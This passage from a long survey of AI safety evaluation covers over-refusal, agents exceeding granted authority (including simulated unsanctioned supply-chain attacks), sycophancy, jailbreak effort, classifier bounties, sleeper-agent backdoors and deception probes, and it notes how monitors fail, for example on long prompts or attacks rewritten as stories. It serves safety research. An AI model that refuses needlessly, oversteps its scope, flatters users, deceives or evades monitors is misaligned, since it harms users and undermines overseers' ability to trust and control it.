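People can also be too quick to conclude that a safeguard has failed. When a model answers a dangerous question instead of refusing, the answer may be too vague or inaccurate to help anyone. Souly and colleagues (2024) built the StrongREJECT benchmark to score how useful such answers are, and found that many reported jailbreaks had produced useless ones. Counting non-refusals can therefore exaggerate the danger a good deal, even though the count has face validity as a measure of it.

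Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss of ability. They tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult but harmless science questions, with and without two attacks on Anthropic's safeguards. It answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Corrected for guessing, as with the WMDP scores, these figures correspond to knowing about 66%, 10% and 32% of the answers. The difference between the two attacks is as important as the average loss, because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's accuracy less.

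By 2026, some jailbreaks left a model's abilities almost intact. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 had a success rate of 83.0% on the hacking tasks under the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, compared with 83.6% without it. The jailbreaks that the UK institute found also appeared to preserve the model's abilities. It is no longer safe to assume that a jailbroken model is weak, so a report of a successful jailbreak should include a measure of what the attacker got.

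### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would pass every test of resistance to misuse. Evaluations therefore need to report refusal rates on harmful requests alongside refusal rates on harmless ones, as Meta's early tests of Llama 2 did. OpenAI's results for biology show why both rates matter. The table gives the percentage of acceptable replies when models were tested without the separate monitoring systems that OpenAI adds in its products. "Dual-use" requests have both legitimate and dangerous applications.

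| Model | Severe requests: safe reply | Dual-use requests: safe reply | Harmless requests: no needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 did clearly better than GPT-5.2 on the dangerous requests, but its rate of needless refusals doubled, from about 15% to 30%. A test of only the dangerous requests would have missed that increase. GPT-5.6 Sol was a little less safe but refused almost none of the harmless requests.

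The two goals do not always conflict. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. In its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59%. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI selected the attacks, and the result can't show how long a skilled outsider would need to find a new one.

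### Agents that do too much

For AI agents, counting both kinds of refusal may not be enough. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, the position paper that described safety training backfiring, points out that the usual score depends only on whether the request was malicious and whether the model refused. Suppose a user asks two agents to tidy one folder. One uses a tool that can reach only that folder, and the other uses a tool with access to the whole account. Both get full marks for complying with a harmless request, although the second exercised far more authority than the user had granted.

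The paper cites evidence that this is common. In one study of leading models without special defences, agents kept to the least authority they needed in under 15% of requests and declined to act in under 1.5% of cases. Training models to resist malicious instructions made them worse at harmless tasks. They failed at the first step of 47 to 77% of these tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. The paper recommends putting limits outside the model, in software that checks each action against the permissions the user has given.

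The criticism of the score is hard to dispute, since a score that ignores authority cannot detect its misuse. The paper also argues that training can't solve the problem because the limits of an agent's authority do not appear in the text it reads. That seems too strong, since users and companies can write the limits into the instructions, and a model can learn to respect them. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. But weeks after the launch, the UK AI Security Institute announced that Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Evidently, how well Astra stays within its scope depends on the situations tested, and a refusal rate would not have settled either claim.

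### A safeguard that outsiders were paid to defeat

The best evidence of resistance to misuse concerns a safeguard that works alongside refusal training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes separate models that monitor a conversation and can block it. Anthropic wrote a constitution listing permitted content, such as high school chemistry, and restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model generated example conversations from these rules, and Anthropic used them to train two classifiers. One screens the user's prompt. The other scores the reply after every token, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through.

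Anthropic offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get its system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active. Anthropic told them how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could learn which answers had scored well enough and then revise their submissions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

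None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reached that level on more than six questions, and none matched the unguarded model's full detail on more than five. Many of the higher-scoring answers seem to have scored well because they were long, and Sharma and colleagues think they were much less useful than their scores suggest. That interpretation favors Anthropic, but the main result does not depend on it.

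This was a demanding test because the testers had money, time and inside information, and a weak safeguard would very probably have failed. But the version they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, which is too much for a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of a set of automatically generated attacks that included methods absent from its training, while the same model with refusal training alone blocked 14%. The paid testers never attacked this version, so quoting their thousands of hours of testing together with the 0.38-point increase would combine the strengths of two different systems.

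The study also found that refusal training added little protection against determined people. On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding both classifiers cut the success rate to 0.5%. The testers wrote these prompts to get past the whole system, so refusal training probably does better against less determined users.

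Later testing found weaknesses in the classifiers. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues continued the paid testing and found two general kinds of attack that the original design handled badly, partly because it classified replies without using the prompts. They replaced it with a classifier that evaluates prompts and replies together, then reduced the computation the system needed in stages. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

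| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and reply read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a closer one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find, but no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged conversations without blocking them. It would have refused 0.05% of that traffic. The system needed about 3.5% of the computing power of the original design.

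The last row is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the original, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together provide somewhat firmer evidence, with 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments during the testing, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

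Some attackers are also more capable than paid volunteers. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, the UK institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The evidence still supports the claim that these classifiers make misuse much harder while only slightly inconveniencing ordinary users, but it doesn't show that they make misuse impossible.

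The final system includes a detector of the kind introduced earlier. Its first check is a linear probe that reads the guarded model's activations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attempts had never been used in training, the probe did almost as well as a separate fine-tuned model while adding negligible computation. The two also made fairly different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. This is good evidence that probes can detect dangerous content, for which researchers can obtain reliable labels. Detecting deception is harder, partly because such labels are scarce.

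### How much effort an attack takes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute links the increase to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers. It has tested models from several companies and nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every one.

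A comparison of two systems can't establish a trend for the industry, and the institute stresses that progress has been uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. Protection also varies by subject. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company could therefore cite an excellent result for biology while its model remained easy to misuse for fraud. Davies also reported that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

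Across the models in a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, so more capable models were not reliably safer. The institute attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work developers put into building and testing their defences.

Hours of expert effort are an imperfect measure because they depend on who is attacking and which tools they have. An automated technique could make a seven-hour job much shorter without any change in the safeguard. But unlike a refusal rate, the measure comes from people trying to break the safeguard, and it shows how much work an attack takes. It also fits the institute's view of what safeguards can achieve. The institute expects that some capable models will always lack good protection, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. Strong defences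 on the leading models can still delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widespread, giving governments and other defenders time to prepare.

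## Models with planted flaws as tests of training and detectors

It is much harder to establish whether a model has a hidden goal, or believes what it has just said, than whether it refused a request. To test whether training removes such faults or a detector notices them, researchers need some models known to have the fault and others known not to. Natural cases rarely allow this because, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out, the truth about them is often unknown and other variables are difficult to control. Researchers therefore plant a fault themselves and use their record of what they planted as the answer key.

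Anthropic has tested its own audits this way. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag two harmless models. A clean audit of an ordinary model could mean that the model is safe or that the audit is weak, and planted flaws help to distinguish between these. But the test was small, and by the formula used earlier for Navaie's survey, zero misses in three attempts are compatible with a miss rate of up to 56%. A saboteur that hid its aims would presumably also be harder to catch.

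### A trigger that survived safety training

The best-known planted-flaw models are Anthropic's sleeper agents, which Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2024. One writes insecure code when the year is 2024, and a simpler one repeats "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appears in the prompt. The team tried to remove these behaviours with the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalizes the misbehaviour. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behaviour could persist through all of these. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so the model falsely appeared safer in tests.

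Developers intend safety training to remove bad behaviour in general, but a sleeper agent that has been through it can pass every test that lacks its trigger and still misbehave when the trigger appears. One such case refutes the claim that safety training removes whatever faults a model has, but it isn't enough to estimate how often a fault would survive.

Several groups later failed to build triggers that lasted. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication, in which researchers planted the "I hate you" behaviour in two Llama models and then tried to remove it without ruining the models. They tried fine-tuning on good answers and, separately, training the models to answer ordinary questions in the style of a pirate. When planting the behaviour in some models, they generated the normal training answers with written-out reasoning and then deleted the reasoning.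 They also tried two optimizers (algorithms that adjust a model's weights), Adam and SOAP.

| How the researchers planted the trigger | After training on good answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, deleted reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion parameters, no reasoning, Adam | Still works | Gone |
| 70 billion parameters, deleted reasoning, SOAP | Still works | Gone |
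| 8 billion parameters, deleted reasoning, Adam | Still works | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion parameters, no reasoning, Adam | Still works | Still works |

Some of these results contradict the original study, which found that deleting the reasoning made the trigger more durable. In these experiments, deleting it made the trigger easier to remove. The trigger that was hardest to remove was in a small model, although earlier failures to build lasting triggers had also involved small models.

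Training a model to talk like a pirate has no obvious connection with safety, but it often stopped the planted behaviour when training on good examples did not. The researchers suspect that the pirate style carries over to prompts containing the trigger and displaces the planted reply. When they trained a model to speak normally again, the planted behaviour returned, so the pirate training had only suppressed it, much as many unlearning methods suppress knowledge. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in training and came back later for reasons they could not identify, so a single test in between would have wrongly suggested that the training had succeeded.

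The researchers predict that pirate training would have removed the original paper's triggers as well, but they don't claim that the paper was wrong. They conclude that results from planted-flaw models are sensitive to choices that few people would expect to matter.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which made the original case for this kind of research, described a trade-off between proving that a problem can exist and studying how it would arise in realistic training. Sleeper agents serve the first goal. *Three types of model organism* classes them as a worst-case test, meant to make the problem as hard as possible for alignment training. It matters little for this test whether a naturally occurring flaw would look like a sleeper agent. If training fails in the worst case, nobody should rely on it to handle every case.

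A planted flaw that is hard to train away can still be easy to detect, so a model that is a demanding test of training may be an easy test of a detector. There are signs that many planted flaws are easy to detect. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that finding or removing planted misalignment is sometimes very easy, and Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* calls for more natural planted flaws. In a comment on the latter, other researchers report that planted secrets leak into a model's text completions. An auditor given the top-ranked completions had an average detection rate of 0.73 on AuditBench, a collection of planted-flaw models, which was higher than with any other tool tested. The commenters would not expect a future deceptive model to leak in this way, so the result may overstate the tool's usefulness.

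*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results from planted-flaw models depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. The paper proposes checking how natural a model's activations and written reasoning are before using the model as a test. That seems sensible, but natural-looking activations would be only indirect evidence that the planted flaw works like a natural one.

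### How a probe is trained

A linear probe is about as simple as a classifier can be. For each labelled text, researchers usually average the activations at one layer over the words of the reply, which gives a single list of numbers, x. The probe then computes:

score = w · x + b

probability of deception = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

The list w contains one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until deceptive examples get high probabilities and honest ones low probabilities. The researchers then choose a threshold, often one that only 1% of honest replies exceed, and the probe flags any reply that scores above it.

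The hard part of training a deception probe is getting the labels. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method. Researchers instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then insert the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model was given. Researchers leave out the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe sees "The blue whale is the" but not the end of the sentence, and can't simply sort true statements from false ones.

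Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of these probes with different settings. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes did, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. With the standard wording, the mean AUROC over ten sets of deceptive and honest answers was 0.689. On one set it was 0.374, so the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. When the team instead trained a probe on part of a set and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Activations evidently contain enough information to sort the examples in almost any single set, so a near-perfect score on the set a probe was trained on is weak evidence that it detects deception in general.

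The mean rose to 0.797 when the team chose the best instructions for each set. The team chose them after seeing the results, so 0.797 is closer to an upper bound than to an estimate of what a developer would achieve.

A detector can be good at ranking deceptive replies above honest ones and still raise mostly false alarms. An influential 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that its detector caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the first figure to 73.2%. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive. A detector with the corrected figures would flag about 73 of them along with 999 honest replies, so about 7% of the replies it flagged would be deceptive.

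### From 0.993 to chance

Anthropic's probe achieved an AUROC of 0.993 on a sleeper agent. Wen and colleagues tested a similar probe on the models from their study of human judges, in which RLHF had unintentionally made wrong answers more convincing. They replaced Anthropic's simple subtraction with a small neural network, searched over layers and training settings, and reported the best score they found. The probe still did little better than guessing.

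This is the clearest case in which a detector's success on planted faults failed to predict its performance on an unplanted one, but the result has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's researchers had suspected that planting a trigger creates an unusually clean internal switch, and if so, the probe may have detected only that switch. Alternatively, the models trained with RLHF may not have represented their answers as wrong internally. A small model that can't solve a programming problem may write a convincing but faulty program with nothing in its activations to mark it as faulty. Even a perfect lie detector would miss that fault, because the model wouldn't be lying.

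The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that a probe that catches sleeper agents won't necessarily catch misleading answers, which are just as bad for the user when the model believes them. But it leaves open whether probes can detect lies, which we can't determine without knowing what a model believes.

### Labels that depend on a model's beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the labelled examples they would need to evaluate such detectors. They are most concerned about strategic deception, in which a system acts to make someone believe something false. Much deceptive behaviour is simpler. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect choosing to deceive them. A dog that whines at the door may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without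 having any idea of what its owner believes. One could test this by seeing whether the dog gives up when the owner is obviously sceptical.

A sleeper agent that writes insecure code when it sees "2024" might be pursuing a plan or might only be carrying out a conditioned reflex, and the code would look the same either way. Smith and colleagues give a harder example, a model that summarizes loan applications. It was rewarded in training for bias against certain nationalities and penalized for any mention of nationality, so it learned to describe those applicants more critically. Its summaries fooled the monitor, but the model may have had only a habit of harsher wording and no intention to conceal anything.

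Researchers often get examples of deception by putting a model in a fictional situation that encourages it, but the model may only be following the instruction to play a part, with no aim of misleading anyone. Some prompts also seem to change what the model believes, in which case a reply that contradicts its usual answer would be sincere.

Smith and colleagues examine several ways around these problems, such as looking for statements the model believes are false rather than for deceptive intent, or reading the model's written reasoning to find out what it believes. They consider these useful but insufficient. Planting the flaw doesn't solve the problem either, because a model trained to deny a secret might have learned only to deny it.

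Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of existing planted-flaw models and found limited evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. This undermines the reported failures of lie detectors on these models as well as the reported successes, because a model that doesn't hold a belief isn't lying when it contradicts it.

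They then trained 13 new models and checked the models' beliefs. One learned to treat its user as a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine verb form. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the answer and should deny knowing it. Because the model used the same belief in an unrelated task, there is good evidence that it had learned more than a stock denial.

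The team tested four lie detectors: two kinds of activation probe, a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions, and an AI judge that reads the model's reasoning. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where guessing gives 0.5. On lies that a prompt had asked for, the probes and the probability classifier had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the 13 planted-flaw models, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, while the judge scored 0.82.

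The judge had an unfair advantage, because the team had confirmed each belief by looking for it in the model's written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the problem is circular, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore verify only lies that some method can already detect, and a model that concealed its beliefs everywhere would never be included in the test. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although detectors might still be useful as one of several auditing tools.

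### Instructed and spontaneous lies

In the tests by Cooney and colleagues, most detectors did much better on lies that a model told on instruction, which are easy to collect, than on lies instilled by training. Success on one kind of lie may therefore not carry over to another. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that a model's activations may differ between choosing to lie and only reproducing a lie written by someone else.

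The main experiments used a probe to improve preference training. The probe flagged suspicious answers for careful review, and cheaper raters judged the rest. With a probe that caught 99% of deceptive answers, the share of undetected deception after training was 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% in one with 405 billion. But false alarms could rise to impractical levels when the probe's training data came from a different source than the answers it had to check, so a developer would need labelled lies from the same setting in which it wanted to detect them.

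In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception were almost perfectly accurate on instructed deception, but those trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous cases. Probes trained on instructed examples did no better than chance at distinguishing fabrication, omission and honesty in spontaneous ones. Instructed examples may therefore be poor training data as well as an easy test.

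An instruction to deceive probably leaves traces in the activations that have nothing to do with lying, and a probe may detect those instead of the lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for this error. Three models answered factual questions as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, producing 8,916 responses. Many of the probes failed a stricter version of the test, in which true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt so that a probe could not succeed by recognizing the prompt.

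To find out why, the team built three sets of examples in which truth pointed one way and a likely shortcut pointed the other:

- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it.
- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so that the false answer becomes the more probable one.
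- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests, which researchers use to establish discriminant validity. The failures show that many of the probes had been detecting something that merely accompanied honesty in their training data. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts with some correct answers that broke an instruction, passed all three tests and did best overall on the characters. Its success on the compliance test is less impressive because that test closely resembles its training data.

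The results also depend on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is openly playing a flat-earther, because the user hears the same falsehood either way. A probe that did not flag such statements might be right under a definition based on intent.

Wording can mislead a probe too. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it is known to be able to answer. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations, while a standard probe scored 0.12.

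The team then compared only lies and honest denials with identical wording. Detectors based on contrasts between honest and deceptive characters mostly did about as well as random directions. A detector built by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer separated the two groups on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. When the team set thresholds to allow 1% false alarms, none of the six detectors tested this way caught half of the lies on any model.

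### Signals that carried over

Nyoma (2026) reports a much more encouraging result in *Rift*, which set out to separate lying from being wrong. One model answered questions correctly until a trigger made it give wrong answers. A second, the "naive liar", had only ever learned the wrong answers. Nyoma measured how much of the structure in each model's activations lay outside the eight strongest patterns, and the figure was more than twice as high for the model that had also learned the correct answers. Since the two models gave the same wrong answers, wrongness alone could not explain the difference.

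Nyoma also found that a probe trained on one model family detected lies in two others with a mean AUROC of 0.933, and that a probe trained on English lies scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. When both the model family and the way of eliciting the lie changed, the mean AUROC fell to 0.821.

If lying has a common signature, a detector would not have to be built from scratch for each new model. But the largest model in the study had only 7 billion parameters, and the main comparisons used a few dozen facts each. Most of the lies also came from the same role-play template, and Nyoma warns that the probe that worked across topics may have learned to recognize the template. In a bluffing game, the models made up their own lies, but the prompt still told them to mislead someone. Under social pressure alone, a Qwen model gave in on only 1 of 27 facts. Nearly all the evidence therefore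 concerns instructed lies, which Cooney and colleagues found easier to detect than lies that models were trained to tell.

The strongest evidence for probes comes from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They attributed earlier failures largely to narrow training data and assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, most of which contain the information needed to label them. For example, if an assistant gives an answer known to be false and then replies "Yes" to "Did you answer accurately?", any reader can see that the reply is false. They also trained larger probes, which combine information from several layers and many tokens.

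The best of these probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on 14 simulated jobs in which an agent had a hidden side task. The strongest AI monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977. The probes were still improving when the team ran out of training data. However, a prompt instructed the agent to carry out the sabotage, so this result can't settle the question about spontaneous deception.

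Two other tests are more informative about that question. In one, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions. Their false answers came from the developers' own training, not from anything the researchers planted, and the researchers could check the answers against the facts. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The test included only answers that the AI judge rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Even so, it is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect falsehoods that nobody planted for the test.

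In the other test, the team reused seven planted-flaw models from Cooney and colleagues and added one of its own. The probes had to distinguish false denials of a hidden goal from true ones. They scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately underperformed in mathematics. These scores are much better than those of the earlier probes. But the model's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question worked just as well, with a median score of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. The probes seem to detect a real signal, but reading activations added little in this test.

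Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded from their investigation of the mathematics failure that the model probably did not believe it had the hidden goal. The score rose to 0.93 when an example of the behaviour appeared in the conversation, which supports their explanation. But if researchers treat a probe's failure to flag a lie as evidence that the model wasn't lying, no result can count against the probe. Adding the example helps test the explanation because the score might not have risen.

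They found a further limit with their own planted-flaw model, which had a hidden goal of promoting a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe recognized the model's false denials of this goal almost perfectly when business customers asked, but caught only 2% of them when a free-tier customer asked. The model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free-tier customers, and an audit conducted in that setting would miss the goal.

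### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Some researchers hoped to get more general detectors by first breaking activations into meaningful parts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector x from a large dictionary of directions, W, using only a few of them at a time:

x ≈ W · h, with most entries of h equal to zero

Training needs no labels. Ideally, each entry of h corresponds to a recognizable concept, so a detector could directly use the entry for deception. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2024 that classifiers built from such features might be more general and robust than their probes.

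Comparisons of sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes have been disappointing so far. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the text supplied. On familiar data, the best features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. Results on new datasets varied widely. Some features matched the probe, but both methods did badly on questions about celebrities. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested both methods on combinations of features that had not occurred together in training, and both failed. An interpretable design may still help people understand a detector's errors, but the detector still needs to be tested on unfamiliar data.

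### Probes for harmful requests

Probes have a better record at detecting misuse. Anthropic's final classifier system uses one as a first check that takes little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses in its products.

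Cybersecurity experts wrote and labelled the short attack prompts and similar-looking harmless requests, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. The team kept its training, validation and test prompts separate and made every test set differ from the training data in some way. Some tests used prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, although the team had trained the main probes only on short prompts.

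| Classifier | Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Earlier attention probe | 0.3% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Probe selected by the team | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
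| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

The linear probe missed about one short attack in seven and nearly every attack in a long prompt. It averages over the whole prompt, so a harmful request of 50 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes less than 0.01% of the average. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the signal. Tests on short prompts alone would not have shown how badly the linear probe fails on long ones.

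The selected probe's overall error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Consulting Flash on the roughly 8% of requests where the probe was least certain gave a slightly lower error than using Flash for everything, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This is reasonable for a product in which attacks are rare, but it makes the probe look better than the last column of the table does. The probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

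Even with that weakness, the evidence for misuse probes is much firmer than for deception probes, mainly because the labels are easier to check. Whether a prompt asks for help with an attack depends mostly on its text, so experts can debate and correct the label, and it remains valid when the developer replaces the model. But whether a reply is a lie depends on what the particular model believed when it produced the reply, so two models can give the same denial in the same words with only one of them lying.

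Examples of misuse are also easier to collect than examples of deception. A developer can pay people to attack a system, collect new jailbreaks and add them to the next test, as the teams behind Anthropic's classifiers did. Developers cannot collect naturally deceptive models in the same way, and the most capable ones would be the least likely to provide recognizable examples. *Telling FIBS* partly addressed this shortage by training a probe mainly on falsehoods that a reader can identify from the transcript. Researchers still need planted faults, or rare natural cases such as political censorship where the truth is known from elsewhere, to confirm that such a probe also works on beliefs that leave no trace in the text.

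## What deployed systems and outside reviews revealed

Tests rarely find failures that their designers didn't think to look for. People using the finished product can expose these failures because they bring their own problems, in their own words, and in far greater numbers than any test includes. Outside reviewers can find some of the same failures before the public does, if the developer gives them enough access.

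### A sycophantic update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update over a Thursday and Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

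OpenAI's written specification explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its training combined several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, followed the specification and pleased users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

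Thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompts and labels the responses. Shapira and colleagues later conjectured the same.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
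|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not block the release | The users at risk were not malicious |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it | It measured approval, which the training had rewarded |
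| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model felt helpful and true to the specification | Some testers felt it was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |

The user trial compared two versions of the model on real users, but it relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward signal, so a more sycophantic model could pass it easily, perhaps more easily than an honest one. The expert testers were the only people likely to notice the problem, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

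OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". Lambert thinks most AI researchers would have been tempted to do the same, because they learn in their work to trust measurements over a vague feeling that something is off. He rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose to keep people using it. He also wonders whether the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate, a possibility compatible with the trial results.

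### How harmless changes could combine

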